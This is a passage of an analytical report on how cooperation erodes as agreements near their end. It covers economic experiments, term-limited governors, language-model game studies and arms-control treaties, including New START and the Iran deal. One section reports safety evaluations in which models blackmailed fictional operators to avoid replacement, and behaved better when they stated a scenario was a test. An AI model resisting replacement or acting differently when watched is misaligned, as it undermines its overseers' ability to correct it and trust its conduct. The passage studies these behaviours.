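Most of the fall in cooperation came from fear, which was justified because second movers returned cooperation only 21 percent of the time in the last round. At that rate, a first mover would earn about 12.5 points on average by cooperating and 16 by breaching, and reassurance alone would not change those payoffs. About half of second movers would have to return cooperation before a first mover would earn more by cooperating. A penalty that made second movers reliable in the last round would therefore also remove first movers' reason to breach.

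### Governors who cannot run again

The stakes are higher for American governors. Many states limit how many terms a governor may serve, and a governor in the last permitted term cannot seek re-election. Besley and Case (1995), in *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices*, used these limits to study the years from 1950 to 1986.

Besley and Case looked at how policy changed within the same state when its governor became ineligible for re-election, because states with term limits may differ from states without them in ways that would make a direct comparison misleading. They also adjusted for changes that affected the whole country in a given year. They found that taxes and spending responded to a binding limit when the governor was a Democrat. They report that the resulting cycle in state budgets lowered incomes in the state while the limit applied.

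In a 1993 draft of the same paper, Besley and Case found that the Democrats seemed to do worse at the polls after a Democratic governor's final term. A party outlasts its governors, so it should want to restrain them, but the Democrats evidently didn't restrain these governors enough.

Term-limited governors also differ from newcomers in ways that following each state over time does not correct for. Where the limit is two terms, every governor who faces it has already won re-election and has several years of experience. These governors are probably better at the job than the average newcomer, which could hide any damage from no longer having to seek re-election. In later data, the tendency of term-limited governors to tax and spend more gradually disappeared, which seemed to fit that suspicion.

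In *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011) separated the effect of the end date from the effect of selection and experience. To isolate the effect of the end date, they compared first-term governors in states that allowed only one term, who could not run again, with first-term governors in two-term states, who could. To measure the effect of selection and experience, they compared governors who faced the same limit on running again but were serving different terms.

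Economic growth was higher, and taxes, spending and borrowing costs were lower, under governors who could run again than under those who could not. Re-elected governors differed from first-term governors in the same ways and by similar amounts, so the effect of experience can offset the effect of losing the re-election incentive in a final term. As states moved from one-term to two-term limits, more of the governors facing a limit were experienced. This would explain why the earlier difference between governors who could and could not run again faded even though the incentive still mattered. Because states choose their own limits, even this comparison relies on adjusting properly for other differences between them.

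### Chief executives about to leave

The corporate evidence is less clear. *Executive incentives and the horizon problem* (Dechow and Sloan, 1991) studied companies in industries that do a lot of research. Spending on research lowers profits immediately and may not pay off until the chief executive has left. The paper found that chief executives spent less on research in their final years in office, but that the reduction was smaller if they owned more of the company's stock. Departing executives who keep their stock have a reason to care about what happens to the company after they leave.

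A chief executive's departure is harder to interpret than a governor's term limit, which the law sets in advance. Boards often replace chief executives after bad results, and a company with bad results may cut research whoever is in charge. Dechow and Sloan found no evidence that poor performance explained the cuts in their sample. But *Financial performance surrounding CEO turnover* (1993), by Kevin Murphy and Jerold Zimmerman, examined several kinds of spending and accounting choices and concluded that poor performance explained most of the changes around a departure.

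The studies measure research spending in general, so it would be risky to assume that a departing chief executive will cut safety work. Outside auditors or public attention may also make a safety commitment harder to cut back. Still, the mechanism is plausible for any cost that a company pays now to avoid trouble later.

### From students to companies and states

The students in the experiments by Normann and Wallace and by Reuben and Suetens played only one game, and cooperation still fell at the end, so people evidently don't need practice to see that a last round is different. Cooperation began to break down earlier only after people had played many games with changing partners, and developers are unlikely to have that experience before they sign their first pact. If the gains from breach are moderate, that pact is therefore more likely to be breached late than to collapse immediately.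 If betrayal does serious harm and the pact is short, few parties may cooperate even at the start, as in the difficult four-round games.

How many months count as "the last few rounds" depends on how quickly the parties can detect a breach and respond. In the laboratory, players immediately see what their partner did. If developers needed three months to discover a forbidden training run, a twelve-month pact would work more like a four-round game, with the last three months as the final round. With the pact's payoffs, the trust needed to start cooperating would rise from 5 percent to 20 percent. Conversely, Embrey and colleagues report that when Friedman and Oprea (2012) let players respond almost instantly, cooperation rose dramatically compared with ordinary eight-round games.

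Organizations may also behave more strategically than individual students. Kagel and McGee (2016) had teams of two play against each other, and they read the discussions within each team. Teams breached earlier than individuals and their cooperation unravelled faster, although it never disappeared. They tried to breach one round before their opponents, usually without considering that the opponents might be planning the same thing. A company with lawyers and strategists might consider that possibility.

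Companies and states can choose their partners and negotiate the length of a deal, while most laboratory players can do neither. Schneider and Weber (2013) let players choose how long to stay together. Those who cooperated as long as their partner did were more likely to choose long commitments, and the long relationships players chose produced more cooperation than equally long ones imposed by the experimenters. A developer that insists on a very short pact may therefore be revealing something about its plans, though it might just be unsure how fast the technology will change.

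The biggest difference is how much a party can gain by breaking the agreement. Players in Embrey and colleagues' experiment earned between $12 and $35, the payoffs were the same in every round, and nobody could permanently eliminate a partner. None of these experiments included the rising gains or lasting lead that might tempt a developer, so although students stopped cooperating in only a small number of rounds, a developer could stop much earlier.

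## What AI models do when they know the last round

What a model does as an agreement nears its end matters because a developer might use AI agents to carry out a pact, and an AI system might itself be party to one that expires. Researchers have studied this by describing the economists' games to language models in text. Several models keep cooperating in a round they know is the last, which few students do, while others cooperate until that round and then breach every time.

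### Five models and ten rounds

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (2026), Pal, Mallela and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B. The payoffs were the same as in the twelve-month pact, and the prompts labeled the two choices L and R to avoid the usual prisoner's dilemma terms.

Earlier studies had mostly recorded whole games, but Pal and colleagues asked each model what it would do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, asking each question 50 times. The answers describe a complete strategy for a player that remembers one round, so the researchers could calculate how that strategy would perform against opponents the model had never played.

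When told only that the interaction would last "several rounds", all five models cooperated after a round of mutual cooperation. Four always cooperated in the first round, and Gemini did so 41 times out of 50. After a partner exploited them, four models always breached, while Llama cooperated 13 times out of 50.

The models then played ten-round games against each other and against copies of themselves, with the full history in the prompt. Each pairing played one game after reading that the interaction would last "at least 10 rounds" and another after reading "10 rounds". In the open-ended games, every model cooperated in every round. When the end was known, GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and breached in the tenth in all five of its games. The other four models cooperated in all ten rounds.

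A game with only one round offers exactly the same choice as the last of ten, and Pal and colleagues tested that too.

| | Cooperated in a one-round game | Last of ten rounds, known end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 of 50 | Always cooperated |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 of 50 | Always cooperated |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 50 | Always cooperated |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 50 | Always breached |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 of 50 | Always cooperated |

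Claude and GPT-4o could evidently find the more profitable choice when there were no earlier rounds, but they didn't make it after nine rounds of mutual cooperation. They may have been reciprocating their partner's cooperation, continuing the pattern in the transcript, or they may have missed that round 10 was the last. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the prompt asked only for a single letter, not for reasons. GPT-5 ran with its reasoning effort set to high, which may have helped it notice the opportunity.

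Results like these depend on what the models are told about the end. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects its first version, which compared models' behavior in a 15-round game, where they cooperated about 90 percent of the time through all the rounds, with the prediction from backward induction. The prediction didn't apply, because the prompts hadn't included the length of the game.

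### Newer models and the tenth round

Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, and stated the total number of rounds in every prompt. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated in ten-round games.

| | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 59% | 59% |
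| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | Under 1% |

All of these models except GPT-5 Nano played only against scripted opponents, some of which always breached. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 5 percent of the time after a breach, so its 56 percent in round 9 mostly reflects the opponents it met. The change from round 9 to round 10 better shows the effect of the last round. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 cooperated as often in round 10 as in round 9, but Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating altogether.

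Each of the larger models played each opponent only once in each game, so the percentages are rough. A few of the games were not prisoner's dilemmas, and in those it may make sense for a player to cooperate even in the last round.

Affonso suggests that the Claude models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but acknowledges that they may not be inclined to apply backward induction. He compares Gemini 3 Pro with the rational player in the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues, who appears loyal until late in the game. The Gemini 3 models' written explanations fit this comparison, as they often mentioned trust through round 9 and switched to the language of defection in round 10. Gemini 3 Pro's first nine rounds gave no warning that it would defect in the tenth.

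Even Gemini 3 Pro didn't follow backward induction all the way, which would have meant breaching from round 1. Cooperation gradually fell before the last round in most of these models, but scripted opponents that breach at random or never forgive would cause that anyway, so the data don't clearly show unravelling.

Smaller models may not react to the end. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that a model with 32 billion parameters contributed more to a shared fund when the game had no fixed end. But when the prompt identified the final round, the model still contributed its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings tested. The paper suggests that backward induction may appear only in larger models. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because Claude Opus 4.6, a large model, cooperated as much in round 10 as in round 9.

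Two studies from October 2026 cover more recent models. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* found that Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 all cooperated much more with generous partners than with exploitative ones. The three models behaved fairly similarly overall but differed in the last round.

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five models in a group game: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Six players start with 40 units each and can pay 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe may destroy everything they have kept. The group reaches exactly 120 if every player pays 2 each round.

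In groups that mixed two models, one player that stopped paying in the last round often made the group fail when the others paid exactly their share. Skipping the payment was a bad choice even for that player. It would keep 22 units instead of 20 but leave the pool at 118, 2 short of the target, which is worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe is below about 9 percent. Huynh and colleagues ran these mixed groups at 10, 50 and 90 percent, all above that threshold.

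The prompt didn't show the running total, so a model may have miscounted or treated the last payment as optional without checking. Groups that had paid more than they needed could cover the shortfall, but an arrangement that needs everyone to comply fully on the last day has no such margin.

### When the game could end after any round

Pal and colleagues also told the models that each round had a 1, 10, 20 or 50 percent chance of being the last. With the pact's payoffs, cooperation can survive at all four levels, though only just at 50 percent. Claude and Llama gave essentially the same answers at every level. Gemini almost always cooperated in the first round when the chance of ending was 1 percent, but less than half the time when it was 50 percent. After exploiting its partner, GPT-5 returned to cooperation 43 times out of 50 at 1 percent and 9 times out of 50 at 50 percent.

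Llama ignored the chance that the game would end, but this did it no harm. It cooperated until its partner breached and then breached in every round after that, which is an equilibrium at all four levels. Claude was easier to exploit because it always resumed cooperating after a round in which both players had breached. An opponent that breached every round would alternate between 5 points and 1, starting with 5. Each pair of rounds would average 3 points, the same as for an honest partner, so the opponent would gain whenever the game stopped after an odd number of rounds.

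GPT-4, an older model, reacted far more strongly. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata et al., 2025) found that it normally cooperated until its partner's first breach and then never again. According to Pal and colleagues' summary, it breached in every round once the prompt mentioned any chance, however small, that the game would end. GPT-4o kept cooperating in the same situation.

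In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments and asked models to explain their moves. Models from OpenAI, Google and, in one case, Anthropic played against ten classic strategies or each other. The chance of a match ending after each round was 10, 25 or 75 percent, depending on the tournament. The prompt stated that chance and told the models to maximize their score. Players that scored well gained extra copies in the next phase.

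The models produced nearly 32,000 moves, each with a written reason. Payne and Alloui-Cros report that these reasons often covered how long the match might last and what the opponent was likely to do, and that the models played differently when the chance of the match ending changed. They conclude that this reasoning helped determine the moves.

A model can mention the horizon and still misjudge it, as one of their examples shows. In the fourth round of a match with a 25 percent chance of ending after each round, Gemini decided to breach because the game might stop soon and its opponent had breached twice. The opponent was playing a forgiving version of tit-for-tat, which breaches only in reply to a breach, so Gemini must have provoked both. With a 75 percent chance of another round, returning to cooperation had a higher expected payoff.

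Written reasons are also weak evidence of what caused a choice, since a model could choose first and justify it afterwards. The change in play between tournaments is better evidence, but Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each main combination of model type and chance of ending only once. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are also well behind current ones.

### Mechanisms that restore cooperation

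In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ways of getting models to cooperate when each is instructed to maximize its own points. They used four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and six models or model settings, among them Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. On their scale, 0 percent is the payoff when everyone breaches and 100 percent when everyone cooperates.

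| Mechanism | What it adds to the game | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing; the models play once | 7% |
| Reputation | A new partner each round, whose record is visible | 23–32% |
| Repetition | The same partner, with an 80% chance of another round | 59% |
| Mediation | A mediator that can move for the players under published rules | 70% |
| Contracts | Payments between players that depend on their moves | 80% |

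Reputation worked less well when models could also see the records of their partner's earlier partners. Repetition and reputation both depend on future rounds, and Tewolde and colleagues stress that players must not know when the rounds will end.

Mediation and contracts are more useful for the end-game problem because they worked in one-round games, which have the same incentives as a last round. In the study's prisoner's dilemma, players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both breach. If only one breaches, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. If they agree that anyone who breaches alone must give the other player 1.5 points, both end up with 1.5 when only one breaches. Each player then scores higher by cooperating, whatever the other does, even if they never play again.

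The models had to write and vote on the contracts and mediators' rules themselves, and some did this poorly. GPT-4o reached only 45 percent with contracts. Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population whose users kept switching to higher-scoring models. The average fell to 2 percent without any mechanism but rose to at least 99 percent with repetition, mediation or contracts.

The software enforced these contracts automatically by tracking every move and transferring the points. Two developers would have to arrange their own way to judge compliance and collect what was owed, possibly after the pact had ended.

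### Models that learn they will be replaced

A model loses nothing when a ten-round game ends. Some safety evaluations are closer to the situation of an AI system nearing its own end date, because the model comes across information that its operator is about to replace it.

The best-known example is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 16 models from several developers ordinary business goals and access to email at fictional companies. In some versions, the model learned that the company planned to replace it, and in others it learned that the company's aims had changed. Models from every developer sometimes chose harmful acts, including blackmail. Some did so to avoid replacement even when their successor would have pursued the same goal.

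The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to prevent the replacement, and they knew of no such case in real use when they published. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so their rates are a poor guide to how current models behave.

This behaviour differs from the end-game problem. GPT-5 breached in round 10 because no round followed, whereas these models acted to prevent their replacement. A system could show one behaviour without the other, for example by accepting its replacement but neglecting its duties in its last week. Nobody in the evaluation offered the model anything for accepting replacement, so the results can't show whether a model would keep such a bargain.

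Researchers could test this more closely by telling a model well in advance when its deployment will end and giving it duties that last until then. They could compare its compliance early and late in the period with that of a copy given no end date.

### From simple games to real deployments

Most of these experiments use payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, which appear throughout the literature on the prisoner's dilemma. A model's training data probably includes many discussions of that game, and calling the choices L and R doesn't disguise it. The model may therefore recall the recommended answer without working out the incentives. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players* attributes its 32-billion-parameter model's response to the horizon to a single learned association of this kind.

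Small differences in a prompt can also matter more than the horizon. GPT-4o never cooperated in Pal and colleagues' one-round games, but it cooperated about half the time in most of the one-round games in *CoopEval*. When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o went from usually or always cooperating in the first round to never cooperating in it. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) found that a brief reminder to think about the total payoff made several small reasoning models more likely to cooperate in return.

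This sensitivity arises partly because the models have no real stakes. Points don't matter to a model unless the prompt gives it a reason to seek them. In Huynh and colleagues' group game, four of the five models contributed to the pool even when there was no risk of catastrophe and contributing could only lower their own payoff. Most contributed less when told in the prompt that only their own payoff mattered. Several also correctly identified the strategy that would earn more, yet kept contributing about the same amount. An agent's behavior near the end of a pact may therefore depend heavily on the goal its company has given it, and a model that explains the incentives correctly may still not follow them.

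Awareness of being tested is a bigger problem in the replacement evaluations. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 percent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 7 percent of those in which it stated that it was a test. The two groups of runs may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't prove that the belief caused the behaviour. But it does suggest that good conduct in an obvious test, such as a ten-round game with numbered rounds and a table of points, is weak evidence of how a model will behave in deployment.

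Students began to breach earlier after playing many games, but a model normally starts each game with no record of earlier ones. Researchers have to supply that experience in the prompt, as Jung and colleagues did by giving their models anonymous totals from earlier matches. *The Memory Curse* (2026) argues that longer recall of past play weakens models' intention to cooperate, even when each round has a 99 percent chance of being followed by another.

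A model's behavior can also change between versions. In Affonso's games, cooperation fell from 50 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 2 percent for GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. A company that upgrades its agents in month 11 of a pact may therefore change how they behave in month 12 without anyone intending it.

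## What fixed-term treaties show

States have far more experience with end dates than AI developers do, and they keep choosing them. Most of the international agreements that the political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied have one. End dates probably do something useful for states that the theory of a last round leaves out, though states may also be repeating a mistake.

### A finite term as insurance

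*Contracting around International Uncertainty*, the first article to test this, treats an end date as a kind of insurance. When states sign an agreement, they know roughly how they will share the gains, but a crop failure or a new technology can leave one state with much less than it expected. Under a permanent agreement, that state has to accept the loss or break the agreement, whereas if the agreement ends in five years, it can wait and negotiate better terms. Neither state knows in advance which of them will need the end date, so both may want one.

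Besides the effect of uncertainty, the article's formal model predicts that states will use finite terms more when they dislike risk more, and less when finite terms are burdensome. All three predictions held in the article's sample.

A simplified example shows why fixed-term treaties make sense. Suppose an agreement yields 10 points a year, which two states split equally. After five years the split will become unequal, and each state is equally likely to get the larger share. Under a permanent agreement, they have to keep the new split. Under a five-year agreement, they can restore the equal one, but they have to pay for another negotiation. Suppose also that each state values its yearly income at the square root of its points, a common way to represent dislike of risk.

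| Split after the change | Certain income worth as much to a state as the gamble | Most it would pay each year to restore 5–5 |
|---|---|---|
| 7–3 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| 8–2 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 9–1 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

In the last row, the average of √9 and √1 is 2, the same value as a guaranteed 4 points. The state would therefore give up as much as 1 point a year in exchange for a guaranteed 5 points. A state that didn't mind risk would give up nothing, because its average income is 5 points either way.

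A later essay, *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019), describes a larger random sample of 234 agreements from 1925 to 2004, taken from the United Nations' treaty collection. One set of coders judged the problems states faced and another recorded the terms they chose, so nobody could infer uncertainty from the presence of an end date. The coders found high uncertainty in 60 percent of the agreements. Over 80 percent of the economic agreements had an end date, compared with just over half of the environmental ones, according to Koremenos's book *The Continent of International Law* (2016).

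Koremenos also argues that a permanent treaty can be a weaker commitment than a fixed-term one. States may sign a permanent treaty because it is so vague that it hardly requires them to change anything, which she thinks is true of many human rights treaties. She counts a treaty as a success if it solved its problem and ended on schedule, even though it is no longer on the list of treaties in force.

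Copelovitch and Putnam (2014), in *Design in Context*, object that this research leaves out states' history with each other. States that already have a working agreement have seen how their partner behaves and have terms they can copy. Copelovitch and Putnam studied duration limits, exit clauses and dispute settlement procedures, and they argue that earlier agreements explain much of the pattern that Koremenos attributed to uncertainty. The two explanations are hard to separate when states sign a series of similar agreements in an unpredictable market. The objection matters for AI because the United States and China have very few earlier AI agreements, so they may not choose the terms that old treaty partners would.

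Both sides of this debate explain what states write into agreements. Their data don't show whether states comply less in the final year, so we have to look at individual cases to find out.

### Coffee quotas, renewed for a quarter of a century

To raise and stabilize the price of coffee, the International Coffee Agreement of 1962 gave each exporting country a quota, which importing countries agreed to police. A country's quota also determined its share of the votes. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while many African countries, whose production was growing quickly, wanted shares that could change. Koremenos argues that each side could accept a division for a few years that it would have refused in a permanent agreement.

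The coffee agreement's members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 percent in the 1962 agreement to 30.8 percent in the 1983 one. The end dates are probably also why the United States joined, since it disliked cartels but feared that unstable coffee prices would ruin its Latin American neighbours during the Cold War.

The quotas didn't unravel from the last year of each agreement because the exporters could expect another agreement to follow. A country that cheated in the final year would soon have had to ask the countries it had cheated for a new quota. Each expiry was therefore a date for changing the terms, much like the renewal vote that can keep the twelve-month pact from unraveling.

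That protection depends on the parties agreeing on new terms. In July 1989, about three months before the 1983 agreement was due to expire, the members failed to agree on new quotas and suspended the old ones, and prices fell steeply. Koremenos counts the series as a success because it had solved the problems that made a cartel necessary, including the Cold War. But the quotas ended four months before the Berlin Wall fell, and exporters who lost much of their income that year might have thought they ended too soon.

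Limits on AI training could create the same kind of dispute. If a pact allots computing power according to today's shares, a fast-growing developer will want to revise it soon.

### Why a longer future slows the talks

A short term can also get an agreement signed sooner. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2015) found that, in a random sample of agreements, those without a finite term took twice as long to negotiate as short-term ones.

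The theory behind this comes from *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998), which points out that states have to choose one of many possible deals before they can enforce it. When states expect to deal with each other for longer, a deal is easier to enforce, but its terms will also apply for longer, so states have more reason to hold out for better ones.

Suppose the two developers in the pact prefer different ways of counting computing power, and each would gain 1 extra point a month from its preferred method. While they argue, each gets 1 point a month instead of the 3 it would get under a pact, so each loses 2 points for every month of delay. In a twelve-month pact, the preferred method adds 12 points in total, so a developer that holds out for more than six months loses more than it can gain, even if the other gives in. In a ten-year pact, the preferred method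 adds 120 points, so a developer could hold out for up to five years and still come out ahead.

The finding by Bearce and colleagues is a correlation, and something else may explain part of it. A difficult subject could lead states both to negotiate for longer and to want a permanent agreement. A short agreement also brings the negotiators back sooner. If the first negotiation takes one year instead of two, a single one-year renewal negotiation cancels the time saved. Even so, an early start probably matters more in AI than in most fields, because a limit that takes an extra two years to negotiate may take effect after the models it was meant to prevent have been built.

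### New START

New START, the nuclear arms treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, had no successor when it ended. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers, including those not deployed. The treaty took effect on 5 February 2011 for a ten-year term, which the two governments could extend once, by up to five years.

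As New START's first end date approached, the United States tried to use it as leverage. In late 2020 the Trump administration offered a short extension if Russia accepted new verification measures and a freeze on warheads, but Russia refused. President Biden took office with 16 days left and agreed with President Putin to extend the treaty by the full five years (Federation of American Scientists, 2026, *The Aftermath*). The treaty allowed no further extension.

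Inspectors had been making 18 visits a year under New START, but the visits stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026). In February 2023, Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He demanded that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and that any arms control talks include France and Britain. Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States responded by doing the same.

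Russia doesn't seem to have used the suspension to go far above the treaty's limits. The State Department found no large-scale activity above them, though its 2024 report said that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of that year and may have exceeded it by a small number. The Federation of American Scientists notes that, without inspections, this assessment relied on satellites and other intelligence. If Russia did exceed the limit, it did so more than a year before the treaty ended.

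On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's main limits for one more year, without verification. Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied, as Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. Negotiators in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed an informal six-month understanding. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing in its place.

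Trump wrote that day that he wanted a better, modernized treaty. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, said the next day that the United States wanted to deal with all of Russia's nuclear weapons and with China's growing arsenal. He added that the United States could deploy warheads it held in reserve. On 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia was still observing the limits and would continue only as long as the United States did.

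China refused to join disarmament talks, arguing that the United States and Russia should make cuts first. China has more than 600 warheads, while the other two are each believed to have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

Talks on a replacement have barely moved. In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant cited a source who said that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, "How America's 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and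 announced no arms control talks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

Lavrov's position amounts to the familiar repeated-game strategy of keeping the limits until the other side breaks them. Russia can follow it because 5 February was not the last round. The two countries will still face each other with the same weapons, and each can answer an increase with one of its own.

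Neither country would have gained much from a surprise on the last day, also because deploying more warheads takes time. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load nuclear weapons onto bombers within days or weeks, but that adding warheads to its submarines would take many months and refilling 50 empty missile silos several years. If both countries deployed all they could, their arsenals could nearly double. Neither would gain a lead that the other couldn't answer. This is the main difference from AI, where a developer might gain a decisive lead.

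The United States prepared for the end of the treaty while it was still in force. In June 2024 a White House official said the country might later need more deployed weapons and had to be fully prepared. A July 2025 law provided $62 million to reopen submarine launch tubes that the navy had converted to comply with the treaty. The work could start after 1 March 2026, less than four weeks after the limits ended. An end date can therefore change how a party behaves long before that date, even if the party never breaches the treaty.

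Most of New START's problems had causes other than its end date. The pandemic stopped the inspections. Russia suspended its participation over the war in Ukraine, three years before the treaty was due to expire. American officials were also unhappy that the treaty left out China's arsenal and Russia's shorter-range weapons, and they would have been unhappy about that however long the treaty lasted.

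Treaties without end dates have not been much more durable. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes how the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had unlimited duration, in 2002. It left another permanent treaty, on intermediate-range missiles, in 2019. Both times, though, a president had to decide to leave, give notice and defend the decision in public. New START expired without any such decision. Its text allowed no second extension, so even two willing presidents would have needed a new agreement to keep the limits.

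### The Iran deal and a right about to lapse

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 set an end date for a means of enforcement as well as for the duties. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme that were to end in stages, and in return the United Nations, the United States and the European Union lifted many of their sanctions.

| Date | What ended, or was due to end |
|---|---|
| 18 October 2020 | UN embargo on conventional arms |
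| 18 October 2023 | UN restrictions on ballistic missiles |
| 18 October 2025 | The Security Council resolution behind the deal, including the right to bring back UN sanctions |
| January 2026 | Cap on the number of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium |
| January 2031 | Caps on the level of enrichment (3.67 percent) and on the uranium stockpile (300 kilograms) |
| 2036 and 2041 | Extra monitoring of centrifuge production, then of uranium ore |

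Staggered end dates keep an agreement's terms from all expiring on the same day, but the order in which they expire matters. Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, the right to bring back UN sanctions would lapse about five years before the caps on enrichment and stockpiles. After that, the Security Council would need a new resolution to punish a breach, and Russia or China could veto it. A party reasoning backward from the end dates would therefore have treated October 2025 as the end of UN enforcement, even though the caps ran longer.

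The expiry dates in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal weakened support for it early on. Trump named them among his reasons when he withdrew the United States in May 2018. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to the level needed for weapons.

A country still in the deal could bring back sanctions through a process called *snapback*. If it told the Security Council that Iran was seriously failing to comply, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain and France could each veto such a vote, so either could restore the sanctions alone.

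Britain, France and Germany had grounds to use snapback for years but held back, because they could use it only once and the threat of it gave Iran a reason to bargain. As 18 October 2025 approached, they had less reason to wait, since they could not carry out the threat after that date. Snapback took 30 days to take effect, so in practice they had to trigger it by about 18 September.

In the summer of 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites, Britain, France and Germany offered to extend the October deadline for restoring UN sanctions on Iran. In return, they wanted Iran to resume talks with the United States, let inspectors back in and account for its enriched uranium. They decided that Iran had not done enough and began the process of restoring the sanctions on 28 August. On 19 September the Security Council failed to pass a resolution that would have kept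 the sanctions lifted. A week later it rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time, three weeks before the deadline. Iran, Russia and China called the move illegitimate and treated Resolution 2231, which had lifted the sanctions, as having expired on 18 October.

The Europeans had other reasons to act, including the loss of inspections after the June bombing, but Iran's main violations were several years old by then. The offer to extend the deadline is the best evidence that they acted when they did because of the deadline, since it suggests that the three governments would have waited if they could have kept the right to act later.

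As an agreement's end date approaches, parties are tempted to put off their duties until they lapse and to use their rights while they still can. Suppose an AI pact lets each developer demand an inspection or claim a penalty only until 31 December. We should expect a rush of claims in the autumn, some of them based on weak evidence, just as the developers are trying to negotiate a renewal. A survival clause of the kind used in investment treaties would remove the hurry by letting developers use these rights after the pact ends.

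### Draft agreements on superintelligence

The most detailed draft of an AI treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has no end date. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban any training run using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. A state could leave if "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk, a condition borrowed from arms control treaties.

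A state would have to give 12 months' notice to leave. During that year, it would have to hand over or destroy its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. After leaving, if there were credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence, it could still face the draft's "Protective Actions", which range from cyber operations to military strikes.

Under these terms, one government's failure to answer an offer couldn't cause the limits to lapse, as it did with New START. But New START's inspections stopped while the treaty was still in force, and inspections are a weakness in the draft too. Inspecting a suspected secret site would require consensus in an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Each could still use its intelligence services to monitor the other,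 as the United States did with Russia after 2023. That worked adequately for missiles and warheads, but a forbidden training run may be harder to detect from outside.

Once a state gave notice, everyone would know its last day in the agreement, which creates an end-game problem. The draft deals with this by removing what the state could gain, since a country with no large chip clusters can't start a big training run the day after it leaves. But the draft requires the most of a state when it has the least reason to comply. A government that had decided to race would do better to cheat in secret than to give notice and surrender its chips.

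Scher and colleagues concede that it is hard to create barriers to withdrawal. They cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons despite sanctions. One of their stronger options is a switch that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips. Without something like it, the agreement depends on a threat of force, which may not be credible against a country with nuclear weapons.

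Under the draft, the right to take Protective Actions never expires, so countries would not face the kind of deadline that hurried the Europeans over Iran. They could still strike early in response to a withdrawal notice if they expected the withdrawing country to become harder to stop.

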